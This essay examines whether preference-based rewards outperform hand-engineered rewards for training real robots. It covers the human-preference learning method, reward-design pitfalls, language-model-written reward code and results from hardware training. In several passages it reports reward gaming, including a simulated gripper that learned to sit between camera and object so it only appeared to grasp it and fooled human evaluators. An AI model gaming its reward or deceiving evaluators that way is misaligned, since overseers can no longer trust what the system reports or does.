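# Whether preference-based rewards beat hand-engineered rewards for real robot learning

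## The claim and what it compares

In reinforcement learning, a machine learns a task through trial and error. A robot learns a policy, which is a rule that maps what it senses (joint angles, camera images, contact forces) to what it does next. The reward function gives a number to each moment of behaviour, and over many attempts a learning algorithm looks for the policy that makes the total reward over a run as large as possible, usually counting later rewards a little less than earlier ones. The reward function is the algorithm's only information about the purpose of the task, so the robot tends to neglect anything the function leaves out.

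An engineer can write the reward function as a formula over measured quantities. Alternatively, people can watch pairs of recordings and pick the better one, and an algorithm can fit a reward function to their choices. Supporters of this second approach, called preference-based reinforcement learning, argue that people recognise good behaviour more easily than they can define it, so robots should perform better when their rewards come from comparisons. The claim concerns physical robots, but most of the experiments behind it used simulated ones.

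The difference matters because learning by trial and error takes a great deal of experience. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a simulated one-legged robot needed about 70 hours of experience to learn a backflip. A simulator gets through those hours much faster than real time, and a simulated fall breaks nothing. On hardware, the same training would take nearly three days of continuous running, plus repairs and someone to reset the robot after each attempt. The survey *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2020) notes that simulation provides data at low cost but never quite matches the real world, and that safety is one of the main obstacles to training on a physical robot. Many projects therefore use sim-to-real transfer, which means training a policy in simulation and then running it on the physical robot.

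Where a robot trains also limits which rewards it can use. A simulator provides the exact position of every object, so a reward formula can use those positions, while a robot in an ordinary kitchen has only its cameras and joint sensors. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) point out in *Residual Reward Models* that real settings without added instruments lack the measurements a detailed formula needs.

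### The signals a robot can learn from

A hand-engineered reward is a reward function that a designer writes as a formula over measured quantities. For an arm that must move an object to a target, Cao and colleagues use a typical one in their simulated tasks:

reward = − (distance from object to target) − (distance from gripper to object)

This is a shaped reward. It has terms that guide learning before the robot has achieved anything, because every centimetre closer to the object raises the reward. A sparse reward for the same task would be 1 when the object reaches the target and 0 otherwise. The sparse version is harder to get wrong, but it gives the algorithm no signal to learn from until the robot succeeds by accident. Formulas for walking are longer. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) cites a well-known system for legged robots whose reward combines terms for tracking, motion, effort,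 collisions and contact. The survey also describes the limit of such formulas. A program can compute the distance between two objects from their positions, but it needs other evidence to judge whether something is clean.

A success detector is a sensor test, a trained classifier or a person that determines whether the robot has done the task. Its output usually serves as a sparse reward. With a trained classifier, a robot can learn from a model of human judgement without anyone having compared two behaviours, so not every learned reward is evidence for preference-based rewards. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* that a success judgement at the end of an attempt doesn't show whether the robot was advancing, standing still or undoing its own work along the way. Progress models are meant to fill that gap by estimating from images how far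 a task has advanced.

Demonstrations are recordings of the task done well, usually by a person steering the robot. A policy can be trained to copy them directly, or an algorithm can infer a reward function under which the demonstrated behaviour scores well (inverse reinforcement learning). Either way, someone must be able to steer the robot through the task, which is a serious restriction when the robot has many joints and a shape unlike a human's.

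A comparison, or preference label, is a person's statement of which of two recorded behaviours is better. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 114 methods that use large pretrained models to judge robots, sorts those methods by the question each output answers, and separates "is the task done?" from "which execution is better?". Comparisons can rank a smooth successful attempt above a clumsy one when a success detector finds no difference between them. But a person may prefer one behaviour while thinking both are dreadful, and the label records only the preference.

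Engineers can combine these signals. Cao and colleagues, for instance, start with a hand-engineered reward, or one from another source, and use comparisons only to fit a correction to it. In their simulated tests, this method learned faster than using comparisons alone. The choice between a formula and preferences is therefore less stark than the claim usually suggests.

### How preference-based reinforcement learning works

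Most later work on preference-based rewards builds on *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), a collaboration between OpenAI and DeepMind.

1. The robot acts under its current policy, which is random at the start, and the computer records what happens.
2. The software cuts short clips from the recordings, one to two seconds long, and puts them in pairs. It keeps several reward models side by side and picks the pairs on which their predictions differ most.
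3. A person watches each pair and picks the better clip, declares a tie, or answers that the two are impossible to compare. An answer takes three to five seconds on average.
4. The software fits the reward model, a neural network, to all the answers so far. Ties count half for each clip, and "can't tell" answers drop out.
5. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy on the numbers that the reward model produces.
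6. The changed policy produces new behaviour, which supplies new clips, and the cycle repeats.

In practice the steps run in parallel. The method saves human effort because the reward model scores every moment of the robot's experience, while the person sees less than 1% of it.

People need to keep giving answers throughout training. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the answers at the beginning, the program sometimes behaved strangely. In the video game Pong, it learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and repeated the same rally endlessly. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) explain in *Learning through human feedback* that once the answers stop, the policy still reaches new situations that no person has judged. The reward model has to estimate their value, and where its estimate is too high, training pushes the policy towards those situations. This is a case of reward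 exploitation, behaviour that scores highly on the reward but isn't what anyone wanted, which also occurs with hand-engineered rewards.

Fitting the reward model requires a link between numbers and choices. Christiano and colleagues take it from the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking items from pairwise comparisons. Let R1 be the sum of the rewards that the model assigns to the moments of clip 1, and R2 the same sum for clip 2. The probability that a person prefers clip 1 is then

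P(1 preferred to 2) = exp(R1) / (exp(R1) + exp(R2))

Suppose two clips have reward totals of 2.0 and 1.0. Then exp(2.0) is 7.39, exp(1.0) is 2.72, and the probability that the first clip is preferred is 7.39 / 10.11, or 0.73. Equal totals give 0.5. Only the difference matters, so totals of 12.0 and 11.0 also give 0.73. Comparisons between clips of equal length therefore do not determine the reward's zero point, and Christiano and colleagues rescale the model's output to a mean of zero and a constant spread before training the policy on it.

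The fit minimises the cross-entropy loss. When the person gives a single clear answer, this loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to their choice. If the person picks clip 1 in the example, the loss is −ln(0.73), about 0.31. If the person picks clip 2, the loss is −ln(0.27), about 1.31, and the fit adjusts the network's weights to narrow or reverse the gap between the two totals. The algorithm adds up the losses over all the comparisons in the database and looks for the weights that make the sum smallest. The resulting reward function explains the whole set of choices as well as it can, even if some of them contradict each other.

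A tired labeller can press the wrong key even on an easy pair, but under the plain formula the chance of an error shrinks towards zero as the gap between two clips grows. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume that one answer in ten is random. In the worked case this lowers the probability from 0.73 to 0.71, and no pair can go above 0.95.

The formula assumes that the value of a clip is the sum of the values of its moments, and in its simplest form it scores each moment without regard to what came before. This does not suit some goals, such as a double backflip, which requires keeping count of rotations. In *Preference Transformer* (2023), a simulated robot learned the double backflip from 300 human answers when the reward model took the history of the movement into account, but failed when the model scored each moment separately.

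### Where the promise came from

Researchers were using preferences to train agents well before 2017. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) found that nearly all the earlier work outside a few applied domains used toy problems, such as balancing a pole, and derived the preferences from numerical scores. In one exception, a real industrial arm learned to hand a bottle to people, whether they were standing still or moving, from comparisons with optional ratings on a ten-point scale. The handovers improved steadily, but Wirth and colleagues could not establish how many preferences this took or how close the result was to the best possible.

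Christiano and colleagues scaled the idea up to deep neural networks. Their main robotics test covered eight standard tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, each with its own reward function. With 700 human comparisons, the policies nearly matched those that an ordinary algorithm learned from the real reward. People's answers ranged from half as efficient as answers computed from the real reward to equally efficient. On the Ant task, which uses a many-legged figure, people's answers did clearly better, apparently because the researchers had asked the labellers to favour clips in which the figure stood upright. Each human result came from a single run, while the others averaged five runs, so small differences between them mean little.

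*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* includes its instructions to labellers in an appendix. For Hopper, the one-legged robot, the guide told people to prefer the clip in which the robot's centre moves further to the right, with height as the tiebreaker, which is nearly a reward formula written in words. The eight tasks tested whether the method could recover a known goal from people's answers, but they could not show that people convey something that formulas miss.

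No standard reward existed for a backflip, and the researchers taught Hopper to do one with 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. The robot learned to flip, land upright and repeat. The researchers gave the feedback for this task themselves rather than using contractors. According to a footnote in OpenAI's announcement of the work, members of the team also spent two hours writing their own backflip reward. It succeeded, but they considered the result "a lot less elegant" than the flip learned from human feedback. The announcement shows the two animations side by side.

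OpenAI also published the hand-engineered reward, a short formula that multiplies the speed of backward rotation by one plus small bonuses for height, the work of the joints and backward speed. An engineer could write it in an afternoon, and it did make the robot flip. Learning from preferences saved about an hour and produced a flip that the people who built that method judged more graceful. Nobody else scored the two animations in a blind test. The backflip is an excellent illustration of learning from preferences, but it is only one trial as a comparison of the two ways to make rewards.

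Later work has taught harder flips or taught flips with less human effort. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports a double backflip by the same robot, still simulated, from 1,032 preferences in 34 minutes. A person sorts groups of clips, and each decision yields many pairs. Leike and colleagues warned in 2017 that the method could require several hundred to several thousand pairs of clips, and that this number would have to fall before the method suited real-world problems.

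### Four premises

Stated in full, the claim that preference-based rewards give better real robots rests on four premises.

1. The wanted behaviour is hard to write as a formula.
2. People judge that behaviour reliably by comparing recordings of it.
3. A project with a real robot can gather enough such judgements.
4. The resulting robot is better than the one that the alternatives would have given for equal human effort.

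All four must hold for the same task, which is demanding. Christiano and colleagues motivate their work with a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg, where it is unclear how to build a suitable reward from sensor readings. These behaviours are hard to capture in a formula, but they also require real hardware and soft, wet or scattered objects, where clips are hardest to produce.

Christiano and colleagues found that people give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, which is the main reason for asking them to compare. But people can only judge what they see. The standard MuJoCo rewards penalize large motor torques, and the researchers removed this penalty from their tasks because a person watching a clip can't see torque. On a physical robot, large torques cause wear and heat and use energy. OpenAI describes another failure, in which a simulated gripper learned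 to place itself between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding the object. This fooled the evaluators until the team added thick lines to the picture as a depth cue.

Nine hundred human judgements at four seconds each take one hour, but the robot must also repeatedly produce behaviour for the clips while its policy is still poor. In the MuJoCo experiments, a quarter of all comparisons concerned a policy that had not yet learned anything. Producing these clips takes almost no effort in simulation. Cao and colleagues, who work on reducing the number of comparisons, regard large amounts of human feedback as too expensive for training real robots.

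Advocates leave the last premise untested more often than the others. "The alternatives" include a formula hastily written in two hours, the same formula after another day of tuning, a success detector, and an hour of demonstrations from the person who would otherwise have labelled clips. Beating the hasty formula does not show that a preference-based reward beats the other three.

### Three meanings of "beat"

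The criterion for saying that preference-based rewards win varies across studies. In some, the robot trained on preferences scores higher on a reference reward, a hand-engineered formula used to measure performance. In others, people who watch the resulting robot judge it better. In still others, using preferences takes fewer human hours to produce a result of similar quality.

Scores on a reference reward are popular because they are easy to compute, exact and repeatable. However, they cannot show whether preference-based rewards beat hand-engineered ones when the preference labels came from the reference reward itself. Many experiments replace the person with a synthetic labeller, a program that computes the reference reward for two clips and picks the clip with the larger total. The reward model then learns to imitate the reference reward, and even a perfect imitation would only reproduce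 the original formula. Such an experiment measures how efficiently an algorithm recovers a hidden formula from several hundred comparisons. This is useful to algorithm designers, but it does not show whether human preferences contain anything better than the formula.

Policies trained on a learned reward can still score slightly higher than policies trained directly on the hand-engineered reward. Christiano and colleagues found this with 1,400 synthetic labels, perhaps because the learned reward was smoother and so easier to learn from. But they scored both sets of policies with the hand-engineered reward, so the comparison didn't measure anything that reward omits, such as grace.

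The backflip task went through this reversal. In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (2023), Hopper again learned to flip from preferences, but a synthetic labeller generated them from the hand-engineered reward that Christiano and colleagues had designed. That reward had been the clumsy alternative in 2017 but now defined a good flip, so the test measured how faithfully an algorithm reproduced preferences based on it.

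Human labels do not remove the problem if a formula still determines the score. Gandhi, Oates and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback*, ran an independent backflip comparison in simulation. They trained one policy directly on the 2017 backflip formula, one on human comparisons, and one with their own method, in which people rate how closely the robot's movement resembles a video on a scale from 1 to 5. They then computed the score and also counted the flips by hand.

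| Source of the reward | Human feedback | Best score on the backflip formula | Backflips in 8 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backflip formula | none | 19,860 | 2 |
| Comparisons | 350 comparisons | 2,064 | 1 |
| Similarity to a video | 350 ratings | 3,365 | 2 |

The policy that learned from the formula scored almost six times as high as the one that learned from ratings, though both performed two flips. Gandhi and colleagues note that the high score is unsurprising, because that policy was trained to maximise it. The number of flips is a fairer measure, and the policy that learned from comparisons performed only one. The test was small, with well under half of the 900 comparisons used in 2017, and counting flips doesn't measure how elegant they were. The rating method also benefited from the formula, because the video it used showed the policy that had learned from the formula.

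Human ratings avoid this circularity, and they are the natural test when the goal is a quality that viewers perceive, such as style in acrobatic flight. In a study described in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019), participants trained a robot with two systems, one that used only demonstrations and one that combined a single demonstration with 15 comparisons. Policy training took place in simulation, and each participant then watched three movements from each system on a physical Fetch, a wheeled robot with one arm. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) reports that participants rated the robot trained with the added comparisons as significantly better at the task and preferred to train with that system. The study compared this system only with demonstrations alone, not with a hand-engineered reward.

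The same participants did not find the winning system any easier to use. Several complained about waiting roughly 45 seconds for the computer to generate each new pair, which adds up to more than 11 minutes over 15 comparisons. Published label counts rarely include this waiting, or the hours engineers spend building a labelling interface or resetting a robot between clips. A claim about human effort has to include all of this time, as well as the time an engineer spends adjusting the weights of a reward formula.

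## Why rewards are hard to write by hand, and how often they work anyway

Walking on four legs is a fair test of the premise that some behaviour is hard to write as a formula. Engineers have written many rewards for it and published some of them in full. Robots trained with these rewards do walk, but engineers usually need many attempts to get a reward that works.

### The anatomy of a shaped reward

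*MAPL* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) includes the reward that an expert designed for the Unitree Go2, a commercial four-legged robot. The reward is a weighted sum of ten quantities that the simulator measures at each step.

| Purpose | Quantity | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Speed tracking | Match to the commanded velocity (0 to 1) | +1.0 |
| Speed tracking | Match to the commanded turning rate (0 to 1) | +0.5 |
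| Posture | Vertical velocity, squared | −2.0 |
| Posture | Roll and pitch velocity, squared | −0.05 |
| Smoothness | Joint accelerations, squared | −0.00000025 |
| Smoothness | Change in action since the last step, squared | −0.01 |
| Energy | Joint torques, squared | −0.00001 |
| Foot contact | Time each foot spends in the air | +1.0 |
| Foot contact | Thigh or calf hits something | −1.0 |
| Protection | Joint goes past its limit | −10 |

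The speed terms describe the task. Each equals 1 when the robot moves exactly as commanded and falls along a bell curve as the error grows. A robot told to walk at 1 metre per second gets 0.37 from the velocity term if it walks at half that speed, and 0.02 if it stands still. At lower commanded speeds, standing still earns much more, such as 0.53 under a command of 0.4 metres per second.

The other terms describe how the robot should walk. The posture terms discourage bouncing and rocking. The smoothness terms discourage jerky motion, which does no harm in a simulator but wears out real gears. Squared torque is a rough measure of energy use. The bonus for time in the air encourages proper steps instead of a shuffle, and the collision penalty keeps the upper legs off the ground and away from obstacles.

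The weights are a poor guide to what matters, because the quantities come in different units. If each of the robot's twelve joints exerts 10 newton-metres of torque, the squares add up to 1,200, and the torque weight reduces this to a penalty of 0.012. If the same joints accelerate at 200 radians per second squared, the squares add up to 480,000 and the penalty is 0.12, ten times as large even though the acceleration weight is 40 times smaller. Such weights are hard to choose without running the robot and seeing what happens.

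Even in a much simpler reward, with one term for speed and one for energy, a wrong weight can keep a robot from walking. If walking gains 1.0 for speed and loses 1.2 for energy, it scores −0.2. Standing still scores 0, so a robot that maximises this reward stands still. Halving the energy weight fixes this, because walking then scores 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4.

Training can still fail with the repaired weight. A robot that has not learned to walk tends to thrash. Suppose thrashing moves it as fast as walking would but uses three times the energy.

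| Weight on energy | Standing | Walking | Thrashing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | −0.2 | −2.6 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.8 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.76 | 0.28 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.988 | 0.964 |

At a weight of 0.5, walking scores highest, but the robot's early attempts at it score worse than standing, so the robot may settle on standing and never find a good gait. At 0.01, the reward barely discourages thrashing. A weight of 0.2 avoids both problems. The best weight therefore depends on how the learning algorithm explores as well as on what the engineer wants.

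*PhySA* (2026) reports a very similar result for a simulated humanoid whose reward was written by a language model. Over 150 test runs, the humanoid ended within 3 millimetres of where it started, with its legs swinging back and forth. Earlier in training, it was earning 4.73 points a step, nearly all from a 5-point bonus for staying "healthy", which roughly means upright. A humanoid that walked earned only 4.37, because the effort of walking lost it more points than moving forward gained.

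### Three causes of difficulty

"Hard to specify" covers three different problems, and comparisons do not help equally with all of them.

**The robot cannot sense the quantity.** A wiping robot has no sensor for cleanliness. A person watching a video can see the dirt, so comparisons supply the missing information, but the reward model can use it only if it also receives camera images, because joint angles don't measure dirt. A success detector trained on the same images might work without any comparisons, so comparisons are at best a partial solution here. People also miss things, such as contact force, which is hard to see on video. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark of methods in which language models write rewards, one simulated robot learned to scratch a patient's itch. It scored at least 75% on the task's standard reward but at one point pressed on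 the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms. The exact contact force is available in a simulator, and penalizing it takes one line of code.

**The designer cannot say what is wanted.** This is the problem that comparisons address most directly. *ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-legged robot that should trot but instead pulls itself along with its front legs and drags its hind legs. It earns a high reward for forward motion, although anyone can see that it isn't trotting. A trot is easy to define, because diagonally opposite legs land together, but other qualities are harder to define. For two simulated gaits, a sideways crab crawl and a low spider creep, Sadikoglu and colleagues scored the robots with a formula for foot contact and also asked people to choose between videos. The formula ranked a rival method highest on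 each gait, while people leaned towards the robots trained with *ROOT*. The results pool the votes against all the rival methods, so they don't show that people preferred *ROOT* to the method the formula ranked highest, but they do suggest that foot contact misses part of what viewers look for.

**The engineer knows the terms but not their weights.** Comparisons could also help here, because fitting the Go2 reward's ten weights to people's choices should take far fewer answers than fitting a neural network. But the engineer has easier options. If a measurement such as speed, falls or energy per metre settles which robot is better, a program can try many sets of weights and keep the best. Recordings can also supply the weights. In *From LLM-Generated Specifications to Learned Quadruped Locomotion* (2026), language models propose the structure of the reward and expert recordings fix its parameters,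 although so far only in simulation. Comparisons have an advantage when the weights depend on taste, such as how much speed a passenger would give up for a smoother ride.

### How designers work

Most designers proceed by trial and error. For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners of reinforcement learning, and 92% said they had arrived at their latest reward function that way. For *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) examined ten self-driving papers and wrote to the researchers behind them. All eight teams that described their process had written a weighted sum and then adjusted its weights or terms until the car drove acceptably. Only one of the ten papers fully described its reward and related settings, such as when an attempt ends, so outsiders could not check the other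 nine rewards from the published text alone.

Booth and colleagues also observed 30 experts, mostly doctoral students, who had an hour to train an agent in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent should avoid hunger for as many of its 200 steps as possible, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and thirst returns at random. The designer sets four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. A reward of 1 whenever the agent is not hungry, and 0 otherwise, matches the task exactly, and every algorithm available to the participants could learn from it.

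Nearly all the participants (97%) added shaping anyway, and 53% submitted a reward whose best policy was not the intended one. One expert chose these values:

| State of the agent | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −1.0 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | +0.3 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | −0.35 |
| Neither | +1.0 |

The best policy under this reward is to drink forever and never eat, even though the reward's ranking of individual states looks sensible. The agent maximises its total reward, and it can collect 0.3 at every step by standing at the water and drinking. Leaving to eat risks a long walk back at −1.0 a step. In the sessions, 83% of the experts reasoned by rating how good each state was, while only 30% remarked on how rewards accumulate.

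In the easier condition, with food and water in neighbouring corners, 83% of their reward designs led to the intended behaviour, compared with 47% when food and water were at opposite corners. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) had predicted this kind of error. Designers write a reward that works in the training situations they have in mind, but it may fail on new terrain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore propose treating a written reward as evidence of what the designer wants instead of as a complete statement of it.

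Trial and error also fits a reward to the algorithm used in the trials. Booth and colleagues retested the participants' rewards with three standard algorithms. Of 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid at least in the easy layout, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better than their submission with one of those algorithms. In a separate experiment on 5,196 rewards, changing how heavily the algorithm discounts later rewards reshuffled the ranking almost completely (a rank correlation of 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order). A researcher who compares preference-based rewards with a published hand-engineered formula, but trains with a different algorithm from the one the formula was tuned for, may therefore underestimate the hand-engineered reward.

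The participants worked in a grid world for one hour, whereas people on a real robot project can watch the machine fail for a week and correct the formula. Still, the error rate is high for a task with four numbers, and a walking robot needs more. Comparisons can also help without replacing the formula. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a metric that checks whether a written reward ranks behaviours as a person does, and warns that the check depends on the quality of the preferences the person gives.

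### Why shaped rewards work anyway

Chen and colleagues want to replace hand-engineered rewards, but they acknowledge that reinforcement learning's major advances in legged locomotion have depended heavily on carefully engineered rewards. Much of this success is due to the simulator.

The robot needs its reward only during training, so the reward formula can use quantities that the finished robot will never sense. In the common teacher-student method, a "teacher" policy learns in simulation with full information, such as the exact position and speed of an object in the robot's hand. A "student" policy then learns to copy the teacher's actions using only the real robot's sensors. This solves the problem of unmeasurable quantities for everything the simulator models, but dirt, cloth and food remain difficult.

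Simulation also lets engineers test a new weight quickly, so they don't need to choose it correctly the first time. *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (2026) cites work in which simulators running many robots in parallel trained walking policies in minutes, and other work in which policies trained in simulation coped robustly with natural terrain. Engineers can start from existing reward terms as well. In the same case study, a coding agent took reward terms from openly available code for a four-legged robot and tuned them for its own project. Another way to avoid long formulas is to reward the robot for resembling a reference motion, which is a recorded or animated movement. A language model can now generate these motions too, as in *MimicAgent* (2026).

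Retries help only if someone looks at the result. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* examined 67 policies for walking and crawling on a simulated humanoid. Nine scored above 75% on the benchmark's own reward, and the two human raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers then hand-wrote two simple programs that scored about as well, one that hopped facing backwards and one that rocked in place. An engineer who watched the robot hop backwards would add a term for the direction it faces, but a benchmark's errors remain because its formula is fixed.

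### Reward code written by language models

A program can take over the work of trying rewards, reading the results and revising the code. Eureka, a system presented in 2023 by researchers at NVIDIA and elsewhere, did this with GPT-4. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of AI agents for physical tasks, describes this process.

1. The language model receives the simulator's source code and a description of the task, and writes 16 candidate reward functions.
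2. The simulator trains a policy on each of them.
3. A program scores the policies and keeps the best reward.
4. The language model receives statistics on how each term of that reward developed during training, and writes the next batch.

The candidate rewards vary widely in quality. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reproduces one round with eight candidates for a simulated arm that had to press a button. The best reward led to 89% success and the worst to none. *Weights or Skills?* (2026), another survey, reports that Eureka's rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks.

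Success in simulation did not guarantee a working robot. *When the World Is the Test Suite* reports that a real Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot, had a forward speed of 0.0 metres per second when it ran a policy trained with one reward that Eureka had found in simulation alone. The follow-up system, DrEureka, also had the language model choose ranges for domain randomisation, which varies properties such as friction during training so that the policy tolerates differences between simulator and reality. Real robots walked with the resulting policies without further training.

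*Text2Touch* (Field, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest hardware comparison with a human designer's reward. A four-fingered robot hand with touch sensors in its fingertips had to rotate an object in the air without dropping it onto the palm. The baseline was a published, carefully tuned human reward. Five of the six researchers had worked on that baseline themselves, so they are unlikely to have deliberately chosen a weak one. They changed only the reward and tested the real hand on ten household objects, rotating them about three axes with the palm up and the palm down. Each trial lasted at most 30 seconds.

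| Who wrote the reward | Full rotations per trial | Seconds before the trial ended |
|---|---|---|
| Human engineers | 0.99 | 20.0 |
| GPT-4o | 1.18 | 20.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 1.28 | 23.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.37 | 25.1 |

The best machine-written reward produced 38% more rotation than the human one, with 12 variables in its code instead of 66. Two of the six combinations of axis and palm direction account for nearly all of DeepSeek's lead, and the human reward did slightly better in two others. The result also covers only one task and one human baseline. Even so, a machine-written reward beat a tuned human one on a difficult physical skill without anyone labelling comparisons.

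People still did a lot of work. With Eureka's original instructions, none of the five language models tested produced a reward that solved the task. Field and colleagues had to rewrite the prompt to list every available variable and let the model scale the bonus for success and the penalty for dropping the object. They also supplied the measure of success, a count of how many small target rotations the hand completed. Eureka and most of its successors need such a score to choose between candidate rewards. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) calls this a serious limitation because Eureka can refine a reward but cannot define good performance. The loop also takes a lot of computing, since every round requires many complete training runs, as *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) points out.

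*ROOT* tries to do without the score. After each training run, a model that interprets video describes what is wrong with the simulated robot's movement, and a group of language models revises the reward using the notes from all earlier attempts. Sadikoglu and colleagues ran the resulting trot on a physical Go2 and compared it with the manufacturer's controller and a policy trained on a hand-engineered reward, using seven or eight trials for each. *ROOT*'s trot had the most regular rhythm and the steadiest coordination between diagonal legs, although the manufacturer's controller kept those legs closer to unison. People judged only the simulated robots, and they preferred *ROOT* to other language-model methods in 51% to 63% of comparisons, where 50% would be chance.

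These systems weaken the argument that comparisons save labour, because they leave little labour to save when a project can measure success. In 2017 the alternative to an hour of labelling was for an engineer to spend an afternoon writing and tuning a reward. Now the engineer can write a paragraph of description and a test for success, then leave a computer running overnight. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* observes that later revisions mostly adjust coefficients, so these systems are automating the search for weights, which engineers find tedious.

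Language models can also do the labelling. Chen and colleagues used one to compare simulated walks separately for speed, stability and smoothness, then trained a reward model on those comparisons. The resulting policies matched or beat those trained on the expert's reward, and did better than policies trained on reward code from a language model. However, the researchers tested them only in simulation, and their instructions to the model restated much of the expert's reward formula in words. They also set the weights of the three criteria by hand, and weighted smoothness differently for stairs and obstacles than for flat ground.

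Human comparisons are still useful when nobody can write a test for success. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, the two raters found that some high-scoring robots moved in ways no one would want. The automated loops' scores didn't measure naturalness, so they didn't penalise these movements. People can correct this without labelling hundreds of clips from an untrained robot. REvolve, a successor to Eureka, was designed to let people compare the behaviour of policies already trained on machine-written rewards, and to use their choices to decide which rewards to develop further.

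## What real robots are trained with instead

Most of the rewards that engineers and language models write for walking robots and robot hands depend on measurements from a simulator. An arm that learns on a real workbench lacks those measurements, so the people training it often replace the detailed formula with a success detector, demonstrations, a progress model or some combination of these. A preference-based reward that beats a detailed formula on such a task may therefore have beaten a method that nobody on the project would have chosen.

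### Why cameras rule out most formulas

Cao and colleagues' formula for moving an object requires the positions of the object and the gripper. A real robot can calculate the gripper's position from its arm's joint angles, but not the object's. A camera supplies only pixels, so finding the object takes a separate vision system that can cope with changing light, unfamiliar objects and a gripper that blocks the view. Some projects install extra equipment. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) mentions a robot from 2010 that used motion capture to learn to flip an object in a pan. Even with perfect tracking, an engineer would still have to decide which of the many points on a cable or a shirt the formula should measure.

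Luo, Hu and colleagues (2024) present *SERL*, a software package for training robot arms directly on hardware. They note that a robot learning from images usually needs a perception system just to determine whether it has succeeded. One of their three tasks, inserting a component into a circuit board, avoids this problem because the arm grips the component rigidly. The gripper's position therefore also gives the component's position, and a hand-written rule can check for success. The other two tasks involve a flexible cable and a loose object, and for these a classifier judges success from camera images.

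Engineers can still use shaped rewards on hardware for some tasks. *SERL* lists six systems, including its own, that learned to insert pegs, clips or connectors on real robots. Three used shaped rewards and no demonstrations, while the other three used sparse rewards and 20 to 30 demonstrations each. Either shaped rewards or demonstrations can get a robot past the stage where it never succeeds. The tasks and robots differ too much for the success rates to show which approach is better.

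### Success classifiers, demonstrations and corrections

In its simplest form, SERL's classifier takes the camera images and outputs a probability p that the task is complete. The reward is the natural logarithm of p, so p = 0.9 gives a reward of about −0.1 and p = 0.01 gives about −4.6.

The robot can exploit this reward by finding a position that the classifier wrongly labels as success. SERL counters this with VICE, which adds every situation the policy reaches to the classifier's examples of failure and retrains the classifier after each round. A false success then stops earning reward soon after the robot finds it. Preference-based rewards have the same weakness and need a similar remedy, in which people keep judging new behaviour as the policy changes.

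With 20 demonstrations, SERL's arm learned to insert the circuit-board component in 20 minutes and to route the cable in 31. It took 105 minutes to learn two policies for the loose object, one to move it to another bin and one to put it back, so nobody had to reset the scene. Each policy succeeded in all 100 trials. Policies that copied 100 demonstrations did much worse, and on the circuit board SERL's policy succeeded ten times as often. Researchers at the University of Washington repeated the approach on their own robot with a different peg, and it succeeded in all 100 trials after 19 minutes of training.

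HIL-SERL, the successor that Luo, Xu and colleagues describe, handles harder tasks by adding human corrections during training.

1. A person steers the robot to collect about 200 examples of the completed task and 1,000 of the uncompleted task. This takes around five minutes, and the resulting classifier is usually more than 95% accurate on test data.
2. The person records 20 to 30 demonstrations.
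3. The robot practises. It receives a reward of 1 when the classifier detects success and 0 otherwise.
4. The person watches, and takes over with a hand-held controller when the robot gets stuck or heads for trouble.
5. The learning algorithm draws half of each training batch from the demonstrations and corrections, and half from the robot's experience during practice.
6. The person intervenes less often as the policy improves, and eventually not at all.

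A classifier that is right 95% of the time can still cause problems because it judges many images in each attempt. If it wrongly reports success on 1% of images and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in 100 images is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Real errors tend to cluster in similar-looking situations, which is worse in one way because the robot can learn to seek those situations out. The researchers therefore collect extra examples of the classifier's mistakes when necessary.

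They tested the final policies without human help, in 100 trials per task. The table shows a selection of their results.

| Task | Hours of training | Success with imitation | Success with HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a memory card | 1.5 | 29% | 100% |
| Pick up and insert a USB connector | 2.5 | 26% | 100% |
| Fit a car dashboard panel with two arms | 2 | 41% | 100% |
| Fit a timing belt with two arms | 6 | 2% | 100% |
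| Whip a block out of a Jenga tower | 1.25 | 8% | 100% |
| Flip an object in a pan | 1 | 46% | 100% |

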